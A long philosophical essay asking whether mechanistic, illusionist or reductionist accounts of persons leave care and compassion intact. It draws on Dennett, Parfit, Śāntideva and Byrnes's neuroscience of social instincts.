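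Dennett thinks this habit makes mechanistic explanations seem to rule out the others. A man might seem normal except that he never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects that he unconsciously hates his father, and a neighbour suspects a bet. Then a neurosurgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre, and both theories turn out to be wrong. The Paris patient whose despair came from an electrode is a real case of this kind. In such cases the physical explanation is short, and it shows that the person's reasons made no difference. It does not follow that a twenty-volume physical explanation of everything a healthy man says about his father would also show that his reasons made no difference.

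Dennett's main argument uses a desk calculator. If asked whether it will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6, most people would work out the answer themselves and say yes, assuming that the machine works. If its owner says that he has just dropped it, they can no longer rely on that assumption and will have to look at the circuits, but they have not found the assumption to be false. If the circuits turn out to be sound, the calculator will inevitably give 108, and 108 is still correct. In the same way, causes in a woman's brain may make it inevitable that she concludes she must look for work, and her conclusion may still be a sensible response to losing her job.

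This also explains why it is possible to argue with a causal chain. An argument is itself a cause, since it sets air in motion, moves eardrums, and changes the listener's brain. If someone had called up to Malcolm's man that his hat was in the hall, he would have climbed down. His movements therefore depended on what he believed and wanted, whereas the door would have opened whatever the man at the knob had done. Physical explanations do rule out personal ones when something bypasses the person's reasoning, and this bypassing is what excuses people.

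Malcolm anticipated the reply that the man's intention is a state of his brain, and rejected it because he thought it meaningless to look for the location of an intention. That seems too quick. Sellars points out that a doctor might first think of germs only as whatever multiplies like rabbits and causes disease, and later discover under a microscope that germs are bacilli. Dennett's argument did not require identifying intentions with brain states. According to *Personal and Sub-Personal* (Hornsby 2000), Dennett argued in 1969 that it made no sense to identify mental entities with brain states, because mental entities belong only in non-mechanistic explanations.

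Taking the intentional stance toward someone does not require caring about them. A hunter takes it when he works out what a tiger will expect so that he can shoot it, and a swindler may need to understand a woman's fears as well as her friend does. Dennett says that a further stance, the personal stance, adds a moral commitment, which people choose to make and cannot prove right or wrong. So Dennett, like Sellars, shows only that a mechanistic understanding of people still leaves someone to care about.

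### What makes a pattern real

Malcolm's opponents still need to explain what beliefs and feelings are, if a list of everything in the brain need not mention them. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers with pictures made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. In each row ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the picture looks like a bar code, but a computer program has scattered errors over it. One way to send such a picture is to list every dot, which takes 900 bits. A shorter way is to send the rule and then list the exceptions. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so if five dots are wrong, the exceptions take about 50 bits and the rule adds a little more.

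Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a set of bar code pictures with different numbers of errors. Describing a picture as a bar code plus its errors can be shorter than listing all the data, but the difference shrinks as the errors increase. In the noisiest picture the description is no shorter, and Dennett says the bar code is no longer there, although the same program produced all the pictures.

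He then applies the test to something more like a mind. The Game of Life is a grid of squares, each on or off. At every step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other square goes off. Mathematicians have proved that a suitable arrangement of squares could work as a general-purpose computer, and so could play chess. By one estimate, a version that could also copy itself would need about ten trillion squares. If each were a millimetre across, they would fill a screen three kilometres wide.

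Someone who applied the rule to every square would, like Nozick's Martians, predict each later state perfectly, but might never notice a game of chess or know that the next burst of squares was a rook taking a queen. Someone who did notice the game could predict the same burst by looking for White's best move, but would be wrong if White blundered. Someone who predicts that a man will duck a flying brick avoids just as much calculation.

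A purely physical predictor could be right about the woman at the kitchen table and still miss a pattern that the friend sees. Suppose he correctly calculates that her breathing will slow at twenty to seven, just after the telephone rings. If the news had come in a letter, in a text message, or from a colleague at the door, he would have needed a new calculation each time, because ink, a lit screen and a voice have little in common physically. But each would have told her that the firm wanted her back, so the friend knows that any of them would help, and that a call of the same length from someone selling windows would not. *Real Patterns* makes the same point with a "Free Lunch" sign, which draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more people in New York understand it.

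This also suggests a limit on when to attribute beliefs. Dennett has been willing to attribute them even to thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes attributing beliefs only where doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. The woman's relief at the letter, the text and the visit passes that test, but a thermostat that always responds to the same thing does not.

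Patterns of this kind pose a problem for anyone who wants to know what another person really feels. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, whose interpretations of a woman called Ella mostly agree and predict her behaviour about equally well. On one occasion Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett thinks it possible that, even if she does, neither interpretation is closer to the truth overall, since each treats some of her behaviour as noise. He grants that interpretations can be plainly wrong, but a friend worried about Ella may still find it hard to accept that sometimes there is no deeper fact about how she is.

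### The weak premise

The coexistence argument now looks like this:

1. A person's thoughts, feelings and commitments are real, and a complete physical explanation of her would not show otherwise.
2. Care for her is justified by what she thinks, feels and is owed, and does not depend on these things being free of physical causes.
3. So a complete physical explanation of her would leave the justification of care where it was.

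Premise 2 is hard to deny, and it is close to Strawson's point that people excuse one another for incapacity and not for having causes. Premise 1 is the problem, because some explanations eliminate things instead of reducing them as chemistry reduces water. Doctors who explained seizures by epilepsy stopped believing in demons rather than discovering what demons consist of. Whether an explanation reduces or eliminates something depends largely on how much of what people believed about it turns out to be true. Premise 1 assumes that future explanations will reduce thoughts and feelings, and the examples of the calculator and the chess game cannot settle in advance whether they will.

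Paul Churchland, who studied under Sellars, expects science to discard beliefs and desires as it discarded demons. His 1981 essay *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* treats everyday psychology as a theory, and a poor one, since it explains little about sleep, memory or mental illness and has hardly improved since ancient Greece. Dennett quotes his suggestion that a spoken sentence is a one-dimensional projection of a brain state with four or five dimensions, much as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object. Dennett calls Churchland's prediction a hunch. A neuroscientific account would certainly predict some things that everyday psychology gets wrong, but it might be so laborious that nobody would switch to it.

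If Churchland is right, the woman who says she is afraid of losing the flat does not, strictly speaking, have a fear with exactly that content. She is in some richer state that the sentence captures badly. Most people already suspect something like this about what they say when they are upset. The friend would have to stop treating the sentence as a full report of her trouble, but would still be facing someone in trouble. Giving and answering reasons would suffer more, since it is not clear what a complaint or an apology is if nobody believes or intends anything. Churchland treats pain separately, having argued in the 1980s that neuroscience could reduce sensations to brain states.

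### Pain without the feeling

Illusionism threatens premise 1 where it matters most to compassion. The British philosopher Keith Frankish defended it in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). Most people think that a burn has a felt quality, over and above the damage, the flinching and the wish for it to stop. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness, and illusionists say that it does not exist. On their view, introspection misrepresents brain states as having such qualities, and science has to explain why people are so sure of them. Illusionists accept that pain has all its usual effects, and that burned people are in a state that they call pain and would do almost anything to end. The pink ice cube raised the same difficulty, but illusionism's solution is more radical than Sellars was willing to accept.

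François Kammerer, a French philosopher, described a problem for illusionists in *The Normative Challenge for Illusionist Views of Consciousness* (2019). Much of what people think good or bad seems to be so because of how it feels. An illusionist who agrees that value depends on feeling may have to accept that an operation without anaesthetic is far less bad than everyone believes, or bad in a different way. An illusionist who disagrees needs to explain what else makes the operation bad.

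Illusionists can reply that people have been wrong about what pain is, but that it matters as much as ever. Someone in 1700 who blamed a child's fever on an excess of blood was wrong about the cause, but right to sit up all night nursing the child. The comparison is limited, because excess blood was a theory of what caused the child's misery, whereas the felt quality of pain seems to most people to be the misery itself.

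Dennett offered a fuller reply in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He proposed that people suffer when circumstances wreck their hopes, plans and projects, and thought it hopeless to explain suffering by some intrinsic awfulness in an experience. His account fits the woman in the kitchen well, since her troubles that morning are the job, the rent and the conversation she has yet to have with her son, and perhaps no particular ache. It fits less well for a baby with an earache, who has no plans.

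An illusionist could say that the baby's pain is bad because the baby minds it. But in a thin sense the chess computer minds losing its queen, and Dennett himself says nobody does anything monstrous by taking the computer apart. So illusionists need to say which kind of minding matters, without saying it is the kind that feels like something. They may be able to do so by pointing to how deeply pain disrupts everything else a creature does, but they have not agreed on an answer.

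Kammerer later went further in *Ethics without Sentience* (2022), arguing that phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral significance if materialism is true, and that ethics should do without it. That would extend the problem from illusionists to everyone who expects a physical account of the mind, including those who think pain reduces to a physical process as neatly as water reduces to H2O. Many readers will therefore doubt one of his premises, since they are more certain that agony matters than they are of any theory of what it is. This response is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why agony matters.

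Illusionism applies to everyone, including the illusionist. An illusionist with toothache will still want a dentist, and whatever he thinks justifies his own treatment also justifies his neighbour's. The theory could make pain matter less in general, but it gives him no reason to care less about other people's pain than about his own.

Even if Sellars and Dennett are right that both descriptions can be true together, a person may be psychologically unable to attend to both at once. Malcolm admitted at the end of his essay that he had not proved the two kinds of explanation incompatible. But he reported that when he thought of a string of sounds as the product of neurons, it tended to stop seeming like speech, especially if he imagined a technician controlling it. He did not know whether a misleading picture caused this.

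## The view that giving up the self widens concern

Sellars and Dennett argue that a physical account of people leaves care unchanged, but the British philosopher Derek Parfit reported in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a reductive view of himself had made him care more about other people. He defended reductionism about personal identity, the view that a person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as keeping the same brain, remembering what one did and carrying out what one planned. Reductionists of this kind still hold that people exist. Parfit compares a person to a nation such as England, which is real but consists only in its citizens living on its territory and acting together in certain ways.

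Parfit thinks most people believe that their existence involves a "deep further fact", such as having a soul. They assume that whoever wakes up in their bed tomorrow either will be them or will not, with nothing in between.

### The combined spectrum

Parfit argues against the further fact with an imaginary series of operations. Scientists have recorded the state of every cell in the body of the film star Greta Garbo when she was 30, and can replace any number of Parfit's cells with new ones modelled on hers. In the first case they do nothing, and the man who wakes up is plainly Parfit. In the next they replace a few cells, and the patient wakes with nearly all of Parfit's memories, an apparent memory or two of Garbo's life, and a new liking for acting. In each later case they replace a few more, so the patient remembers less of Parfit's life and looks and thinks a little more like Garbo.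 In the last case they destroy his brain and body and build a copy of Garbo from new matter, and nobody would say this woman is Parfit.

Anyone who thinks that the patient always either is or is not Parfit has to accept a sharp line somewhere in the series, past which the surgeons have replaced a few more cells and Parfit is dead, with someone else waking up in his place. Parfit finds it hard to believe that life and death could depend on so small a difference, or that there could be a line nobody could ever locate. Performing the operations would not locate it. At some point the patient would stop believing that he was Parfit, but in a case like this that belief would not prove who he was.

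If a soul carried Parfit's memories and character, surgeons might replace cell after cell without affecting them until, at some critical point, they all vanished. That point would be a sharp line between the patient being Parfit and being someone else. But memories and character seem to depend on the brain, and there is much evidence that they can survive to any reduced degree. Parfit concludes that there is no further fact about whether a patient in the middle of the series is Parfit, so the question is empty. Someone who knows which cells the surgeons replaced and which memories survived knows everything, just as someone who has counted some grains of sand learns nothing more by deciding whether to call them a heap. Philosophers can resist this argument if they believe that even "heap" has an exact but unknowable boundary, though most people find that view strange.

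Parfit also imagines surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a new body. Two people wake up with his memories and character. He cannot be both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. Yet it would be odd for him to dread the operation as death, because he is as closely connected to each of them as he would be to himself after a night's sleep. Parfit infers that when people think about their futures, they should care about psychological connection, which ordinarily accompanies identity, rather than identity itself.

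### From the missing fact to other people

Parfit found this conclusion consoling. While he believed in the further fact, his life seemed to him like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared. He wrote that there was still a difference between his life and other lives, but a smaller one, and that "Other people are closer." He cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of others. He was describing the psychological effects on himself, and he said that other people may be affected differently.

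A defender of widening who wants an argument as well as a report could put it like this:

1. A person's existence over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, with no further fact.
2. These connections give people less reason for special concern about their own futures than a further fact would have given them.
3. So people have less reason for special concern about their own futures than they believed.
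4. When people have less reason for special concern about themselves, they have more reason for concern about others.
5. So people have more reason for concern about others than they believed.

Philosophers disagree about how far premise 2 goes. Some accept what Parfit calls the Extreme Claim, that without the further fact nobody has any reason for special concern about his own future. John Perry, a reductionist like Parfit, thinks that a person has some reason to prevent a stranger's pain, and only the same reason to prevent his own future pain unless it would interfere with his present projects. On the Moderate Claim, psychological connections do justify special concern. Parfit once defended this claim by pointing out that nobody could plan or even think without memory and intention. He later decided this was a bad argument, because an opponent can agree that these connections are very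 useful to someone whose survival also involves the further fact, and still deny that they justify special concern without it. He concludes that both claims are defensible, and that he knows of no argument that refutes either.

He is more confident about the distant future. Psychological connections usually weaken over time, so a person has far more in common with themselves next month than in forty years. If these connections are one of their reasons for caring about their future, it cannot be irrational for them to care less when the connections are weaker. This is enough for a modest version of step 3.

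Premise 4 is harder to defend, as one of Parfit's own examples shows. A boy starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that it may make him suffer fifty years later. Parfit says that the boy's attitude to his older self is in some ways like his attitude to his friends' aged parents. The boy has as little special concern for his future as the argument could require, but he does nothing for his friends' parents and treats strangers no better than before.

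Parfit still criticises the boy, arguing that it is wrong to impose the risk of a painful early death on anyone, including a future self. This argument extends concern for others to the boy's own future self, whereas premise 4 requires the reverse. The premise needs a further claim, roughly that suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, whoever has it, and that people's special concern for themselves has kept them from acting on that reason. Someone who accepts this claim has already accepted most of what step 5 needs before considering the Greta Garbo thought experiment.

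Parfit's change in attitude may not have depended on any such claim. Fear for oneself takes up attention, so someone who worries less about dying may notice other people more. This is a psychological conjecture, and psychologists have since tested related ideas on Buddhist monastics and on people who feel little connection to their future selves.

### Śāntideva on suffering without an owner

The *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, a Sanskrit poem traditionally attributed to the eighth-century Indian monk Śāntideva, contains an argument for the missing claim. The poem is a guide for the bodhisattva, a person who seeks awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings. Like other Buddhists, Śāntideva accepts the doctrine that no lasting self underlies the stream of mental and bodily events, known as no-self. *The Śāntideva Passage* (Priest, Garfield and Jenkins, 2014) translates and discusses the relevant verses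 from the poem's eighth chapter.

Śāntideva asks what is so special about him that he should protect himself and not others, since everyone dislikes suffering equally. To the objection that other people's suffering does not hurt him, he replies that the suffering of his future body does not hurt him now either, yet he guards against it. He means his body in the next life, and he calls the thought "that is me then" a vain fantasy. To the objection that each person should deal with his own suffering, he replies that the hand looks after the foot even though the foot's pain does not belong to the hand.

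Priest and colleagues note that this comparison is weak because a hand and a foot belong to one working body, while people seem to have separate interests. Tibetan commentators also saw this problem. In Gyaltsab's commentary, which the Tsadra Foundation has put online, an objector says that one person's limbs form one collection and his youth and old age form one continuum, whereas two people are unrelated.

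Śāntideva argues that continua and collections are unreal. Just as an army is nothing apart from its soldiers, a person is nothing apart from passing events, so all suffering is without an owner. He concludes that people should relieve suffering simply because it is suffering, and he sees no ground for relieving some of it and leaving the rest.

An objector then asks why anyone should prevent suffering at all. Tsadra Foundation's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 8.103* translates the reply as "Because all beings agree on wanting to avoid it." Śāntideva adds that if suffering should be avoided, all of it should be, and otherwise people should not avoid their own either.

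Śāntideva's reply, that we should relieve either all suffering or none, works well against someone who wants to go on protecting only himself. It is less effective against someone who doubts that suffering matters once it has no owner. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, observes that people may agree that suffering should be prevented only because they believe that they and those they love will last. If they all gave up that belief, they might stop agreeing. Śāntideva therefore needs a reason why nobody should choose to relieve none.

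The verses about ownerless suffering may not belong to the original poem. According to Priest and colleagues, an editor with different views appears to have added them to a shorter text, in which the reader learns to think of all beings as parts of one body and to put himself in another's place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is more likely that Śāntideva expanded the poem himself. Either way, the two versions give different advice. A reader of the shorter poem learns to count other beings as part of himself, which he can do without giving up the self.

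### Whether compassion needs someone to feel it for

Paul Williams, a British scholar of Buddhism, attacked the longer argument in *Altruism and Reality* (1998). Buddhists usually distinguish two levels of truth. Ultimately only a chariot's parts exist, but the chariot exists conventionally, and people can ride in it. Persons have the same status. Williams points out that a selfish man needs only the conventional level, because he can put himself first as long as he can tell himself apart from his neighbour. To stop him, Śāntideva would have to deny that persons exist even conventionally, and Williams thinks this would be a disaster. He argues that pain is always somebody's pain, so without persons it would make no sense to talk of relieving it. There would also be nobody to feel compassion for, and no bodhisattvas to feel it.

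Others have tried to defend Śāntideva's argument without denying that everyday people exist. In a reading that Harris takes from Barbra Clayton, Śāntideva reasons like someone arguing against discrimination. A landlord can easily tell two tenants apart, but he still owes them a good reason for charging one of them more. In the same way, the selfish man can distinguish himself from another person, but he has to show that the difference justifies caring only about himself. He could point to a lasting self that linked him to his future if there were one, but without it he seems to be relying on a mere convention.

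The philosopher Mark Siderits gave the fullest defence of this view in *The Reality of Altruism* (2000). He argues that the idea of a person is a useful fiction. A girl who learns to think of next year's toothache as hers will brush her teeth, so there will be less pain. But if people keep the fiction because it reduces pain, they cannot use it as an excuse to ignore a stranger's greater pain, just as a fireman cannot use the rules about protecting his equipment as a reason to let a house burn.

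Siderits's account lets us go on talking about the girl and her tooth, which answers the charge that Śāntideva has left nobody to help. But Siderits's defence assumes that pain is bad whoever has it, which is what the argument was meant to support. He can reply that if there are ultimately no persons, pain cannot ultimately be bad *for* one of them, so it must be either bad in itself or not bad at all. Most people with toothache would say it is bad in itself. Harris considers this defence and another by John Pettit, and concludes that both fail.

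Treating pains as more real than the people who have them also raises a problem. Harris notes that Śāntideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, whose members hold that nothing exists in its own right, including pains. Śāntideva was probably borrowing the assumption that pains are more real from opponents who thought that momentary mental events were ultimately real. But if pains can matter while being only conventionally real, it is hard to see why people could not.

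Parfit himself moved in this direction. In 1984 he claimed that one could describe reality completely without saying that people exist. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, he later called this a mistake. Under the corrected form of reductionism, suffering still belongs to someone. The woman crying at her kitchen table is a person, and the distress is hers. The friend would be wrong only if she thought "hers" referred to something beyond the woman's body, her thoughts and feelings, and the connections between them.

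### The same reasoning applied to other people

Suppose the woman is forty, and her friend urges her to keep paying into a pension. Reductionism was supposed to weaken the woman's concern for herself at eighty, because she and the old woman will have little in common. But if that weak connection gives the woman a reason to care less about the old woman, her friend seems to have no better reason to care. The friend is fond of the woman as she is at forty, and the old woman will be different enough for that fondness to lapse.

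Parfit saw this when he considered the Extreme Claim. One argument against the claim is that parents are right to be specially concerned for their children, although no further fact connects parent and child. Parfit thinks the claim's defenders have a reply with some force. They can ask why parents should care now about what happens to their children later. Parents cannot answer that the children themselves care about it, because whether the children have any reason to care is also in question.

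Parfit's method of consoling himself about his own suffering can also be applied to other people's. Before an ordeal, he would replace the thought "The person suffering will be me" with the thought that there will be suffering related in certain ways to his present experiences, and the ordeal seemed less bad. A man could think of his wife's suffering in the same way the night before her operation. If this calms him, he has become less worried for her, so his concern has not widened.

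Harris describes a dilemma for Śāntideva. If the links between a person now and the same person later are strong enough to justify concern, they also justify putting one's own future first, since a person is linked more closely to it than to anyone else's. If the links are too weak to justify concern, a person may reasonably stop caring about anyone's future. Harris calls the first danger egoism and the second nihilism. Vinit Haksar raised a similar objection to Parfit, asking why anyone should be so troubled by the world's suffering if people last through time only in a trivial way.

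Parfit's argument is about identity over time, so it could weaken only the part of care that concerns a person's future or past, such as saving for someone's old age or feeling how much worse a grief is in its tenth year. It does not affect the friend's compassion when she sees the woman crying, because she is responding to distress that is happening now and need not believe anything about what makes someone the same person over forty years. Śāntideva's argument goes further, because he denies the reality of collections as well as continua, and so of the person who is crying now.

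One possible answer is that compassion comes first and the no-self doctrine removes obstacles to it. Someone who already wants to relieve suffering, and who gives up the idea that his own suffering is special, will have more attention and money to spare for others. The setting of the verses supports this reading. Harris points out in *Altruism in the Charnel Ground* that the rest of the chapter consists of meditations for increasing compassion and loosening attachment to worldly life. Priest and colleagues also consider reading the verses as instructions for meditation, though they note that Buddhists often meditate on arguments, so a passage could be both. If this reading is right, the widening of concern depends heavily on the training in compassion, and a person who accepted the metaphysics without that training might become serene but no kinder.

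### Johnston's defence of ordinary concern

In *Human Concerns without Superlative Selves* (1997), the philosopher Mark Johnston rejects the assumption that people's concern for themselves and others ever depended on a further fact. He argues that people care about themselves, their friends and their families directly. Many of them may also picture a soul or some inner core that carries each person through life, but that picture was never their reason for caring, so they lose no reason to care if it is false. On this view premise 2 is false. A man who learns that his survival consists in ordinary connections has learned the nature of something he already cared about, as someone might learn what water is, and he can go on caring about it.

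Johnston also objects to the way Parfit reasons from parts to wholes. Parfit holds that if a person's survival just consists in certain connections, only the connections can matter. Johnston replies that if physicalism is true, everything consists in the behaviour of particles, and no movement of a particle matters in itself. The same reasoning would then show that nothing matters, so it must be flawed. A wedding, for example, consists of people standing in a room and saying certain words, and it can matter even if none of these actions matters in itself.

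Parfit can answer that the cases are different. In the middle of the combined spectrum, he says, calling the patient "Parfit" or "someone else" makes no difference to what happens, because both describe the same outcome. Whether the patient is in pain is a real question, whatever pain consists of. This is a good reply for the strange cases, but Johnston thinks it has little force beyond them. He accepts that a man about to divide might reasonably extend his self-concern to both successors, but he denies that this shows anything about people who will never divide.

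*Reasons and Persons* gives mixed evidence on whether ordinary concern rests on the further fact. Parfit's feelings changed with his beliefs, which suggests that his concern depended partly on believing in the further fact. But he also says that he remained much more concerned about himself than about a stranger, that the thought of great future pain would still distress him greatly, and that his arguments could stun this concern only briefly. He compares his lingering belief in the further fact to the fear people feel at a high skyscraper window even though they know they are safe. Since so much of his concern outlasted the belief, it cannot have depended on the belief completely.

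Other critics, drawing on Kant, accept Parfit's metaphysics for the sake of argument but say that people still have good practical reasons to set it aside when deciding what to do. A woman choosing between two jobs, for example, has to think of whoever starts work on Monday as herself. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that these replies fail. Even if they succeeded, they would explain only why people must think of themselves as lasting, not why they should care about anyone else.

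### Desert and loyalty to earlier selves

Defenders of widening often expect that people who give up the self will also blame each other less. Parfit treats desert as he treats self-concern. He finds it defensible to claim that only the further fact could make people deserve punishment for past crimes, so that nobody deserves any, and also defensible to deny this. He prefers to say that people deserve less punishment when they are less connected to who they were at the time of the crime. For example, he thinks that a ninety-year-old who rightly holds the Nobel Peace Prize, and who confesses to injuring a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty, may no longer deserve to be punished because he has so little in common with the young man who did it.

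Many people will be glad to see resentment fade, but credit for good deeds would fade too. If the ninety-year-old had saved a child from drowning at twenty, he would by the same reasoning deserve less gratitude for it now. Geoffrey Madell, another philosopher whom Parfit quotes, says that shame, remorse, pride and gratitude all depend on rejecting Parfit's kind of view. People can defensibly reject that extreme claim, but even the moderate one weakens attitudes that Strawson thought essential to relationships between adults.

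Parfit's example of a Russian couple shows how care can shift. A young nobleman with socialist ideals signs a document that will give his future estates to the peasants, and he makes his wife promise never to let him revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask. She may believe that she made the promise to the young man she married, that this man has in a sense ceased to exist, and that her husband therefore cannot release her from it. Parfit finds this understandable. Her loyalty is admirable in its way, but her love has narrowed and now excludes the man she lives with.

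### Compensation between lives

If someone puts a child through a hardship, it seems to matter who benefits. A painful treatment that will spare the child worse pain as an adult is easier to justify than one that will spare his younger brother equal pain. Most people say the benefit makes up for the burden in the first case, because the same person has both, but not in the second, where the child only loses. Philosophers call the fact behind this judgement the separateness of persons, and many think it limits what anyone may do to one person for the sake of others.

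Parfit argues that reductionism widens the scope of fairness but may also make it less important. The child has few psychological connections with the adult he will become, so it may be somewhat unfair to burden him even for his own later good. But reductionism also makes the difference between one life and another less deep, so unfairness between lives may matter less, and the utilitarian aim of the least suffering overall, whoever has it, becomes more plausible. Parfit claims that a stranger's happiness may outweigh the child's burden, and that reductionism makes this easier to accept, but he does not claim that this happiness can compensate the child.

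The idea that a child and his adult self might have competing claims has troubled Johnston too. He considers what some philosophers call personites, which are just like persons except that they last for less time. If they existed, one might endure a child's piano lessons and cease to exist before the concerts. Johnston thinks that personites would have the same moral status as persons, that this is untenable, and that they therefore do not exist. In *Johnston versus Johnston*, Kowalczyk (2022) replies that a plausible ethical theory is possible even if personites exist and have that status.

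Critics have also challenged the step from identity to fairness. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal?*, disagrees strongly with Parfit's case for a more impersonal morality, and Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, disputes the inference from what matters in one's own future to how much the boundaries between people matter. Their doubts seem reasonable. Even if a woman's connection to herself at eighty is a matter of degree, she is still clearly a different person from the one across the table today, and much of fairness concerns people who are alive at the same time.

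Parfit considers two people of whom we can help only one. The second has suffered more in the past, but we could relieve more suffering by helping the first. Someone who cares about equality may choose the second. Parfit says a reductionist may choose the first and give the second person's past suffering no weight, just as most people would send aid where it did most good, regardless of which nation had suffered more in earlier centuries. He thinks reductionism makes this choice more plausible, but that it is still implausible to give fairness between people no weight at all.

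## What sets off concern for a person and what stops it

A mechanistic explanation could weaken care without giving anyone a reason to care less, if most people react as Malcolm did and if tears as well as speech can lose their meaning for someone thinking about neurons. Whether it does depends partly on what starts concern for another person.

### From a face to a feeling

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who taught himself neuroscience largely to answer this question, offers a hypothesis in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, acquires everything a person knows. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has inborn reactions, such as disliking pain and liking food when hungry.

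It is puzzling how something a person has learned can set off an inborn reaction. The friend in the kitchen is upset to hear that the woman has lost her job, but the friend's cortex stores this news as a pattern of connections, with no label that the hypothalamus could use. Evolution could not have produced an inborn reaction to that particular pattern, because the pattern did not exist until the friend heard the news.

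Byrnes thinks the process begins with crude detectors in the brainstem. People have inborn reactions to faces, human voices and the way other people walk, much as they do to anything that scuttles like a spider. When one of these detectors fires, it switches on a signal he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species).

Learned predictors also turn the flag on for people who are not there. These circuits, many of them probably in or near the amygdala, learn which thoughts tend to accompany an inborn reaction, and then trigger the reaction when those thoughts occur. This is why someone who jumps at spiders also tenses up when she hears there is one behind her. In the same way, the woman's sister can have the flag on while she sits on a bus miles away, thinking about the lost job.

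The brain also has to register what the other person feels. Byrnes suggests that when the flag comes on, the friend's attention briefly leaves the signals from her own body, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach. Her sense of how she feels ordinarily has to fit those signals, but for a fraction of a second it can fit the woman she is attending to instead. If the idea of misery becomes active at that moment, the steering part can treat it as the woman's misery. The predictors that recognise misery learned to do so from the friend's own feelings. Byrnes supposes that they stop learning during these moments, which keeps other people's feelings from distorting what they have learned.

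He calls this a transient empathetic simulation but warns that the name may be too grand. The sight of the woman only has to bring a feeling to the friend's mind. The friend does not have to imagine being in her position, or share her feeling for long enough to notice.

The friend's reaction depends on whether their brain has classed the woman as a friend or an enemy. If she is a friend, her misery is unpleasant to them and her relief is pleasant. If she is an enemy, these feelings reverse, and the same circuit produces spite. The friend reacts more strongly when more seems to be at stake in dealing with the woman, so people tend to respond more to a boss's mood than to a neighbour's.

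*Social drives 1*, a follow-up from 2025, uses the term "sympathy reward" for the pleasure and displeasure that people feel on behalf of those they like. Reward here means a brain signal from which a person learns what to seek or avoid. Byrnes argues that thoughts alone must be able to trigger it, because if spiders were unpleasant only while in view, people would learn to close their eyes when they saw one.

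Byrnes says he is sure of the division of the brain, the detectors, the flag and the predictors. He feels fairly good about the brief simulation, and he calls the circuit for compassion and spite speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has yet found the flag, though. He guesses that it is in one of the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and he suggests looking for it by tracing the connections from the face detector.

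He also mentions an experiment in which rats freed trapped rats, but only those they were friendly with, as his circuit would lead one to expect. But he points out that rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding, which would not require simulating its feelings.

### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Suppose a neighbour hears the woman crying through the wall. On Byrnes's account, he could fail to feel sympathy for her in five ways:

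- He may not think about her at all.
- He may think about her without any gut sense that she is a person. Byrnes's examples are attending to someone's deformities instead of their face, and feeling that someone is an automaton whose movements don't come from felt desires.
- He may see her as an enemy, in which case her crying will please him.
- He may feel that she is unimportant, which reduces his sympathy without removing it.
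- He may believe that she is fine when she isn't.

Seeing her as an automaton comes closest to what defenders of displacement fear. But Byrnes describes a visceral impression, which may have little to do with the neighbour's beliefs about the brain. People can feel sorry for a teddy bear while knowing that it contains only stuffing. If that knowledge does not stop their sympathy, it is not obvious that a neurologist's knowledge would stop sympathy for a sobbing woman, whose face and voice are just what the detectors respond to.

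Mechanistic understanding could still affect care by changing what people attend to. A doctor studying a scan or a table of hormone levels is not looking at a face or hearing a voice. If Byrnes is right, the flag may then stay off, whether the doctor thinks people are mechanisms or believes they have souls.

People can also have a motive to suppress their sympathy. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to witness, and the neighbour can relieve that feeling by helping or by shutting the suffering out. The easiest way to shut it out is to turn up the television, but Byrnes thinks people also persuade themselves, without quite noticing, that the sufferer is an enemy, or unimportant, or doing well, or not really a person. He is puzzled that anyone continues to pay attention. He suggests that people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion, that anxiety draws their attention back,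 and that love and a general drive to be with other people keep them engaged.

This would explain why the objective attitude can be a refuge, as Strawson thought. If so, people should be most drawn to mechanistic descriptions when suffering is hard to watch and they cannot relieve it, and less drawn when they could easily help.

Sympathy does not guarantee the kind of relationship Strawson valued either. Byrnes notes that sympathy reward on its own would push people to slip a perfect antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against her wishes. He thinks a separate drive for other people's approval usually stops them.

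### Seeing a mind

Psychologists have also studied this question by asking what kind of mind people attribute to others. Fiske (2009), in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization*, holds that people must recognise that someone has a mind before they can empathise with that person. Theriault and Young, in *Taking an “Intentional Stance” on Moral Psychology*, review research suggesting that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act for a purpose) and experience (the capacity to feel things such as pain and pleasure). People tend to credit a robot with complex goals but not much feeling, and a baby with feelings but little ability to form plans.

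Moral concern seems to follow experience more closely than agency, since people treat a chess computer as an agent without caring what happens to it. The philosopher Philip Robbins and the cognitive scientist Anthony Jack therefore argued in 2006 that Dennett's intentional stance was incomplete, and added a phenomenal stance, which means treating someone as having feelings. A nurse could take this stance towards a patient too confused to have any plans.

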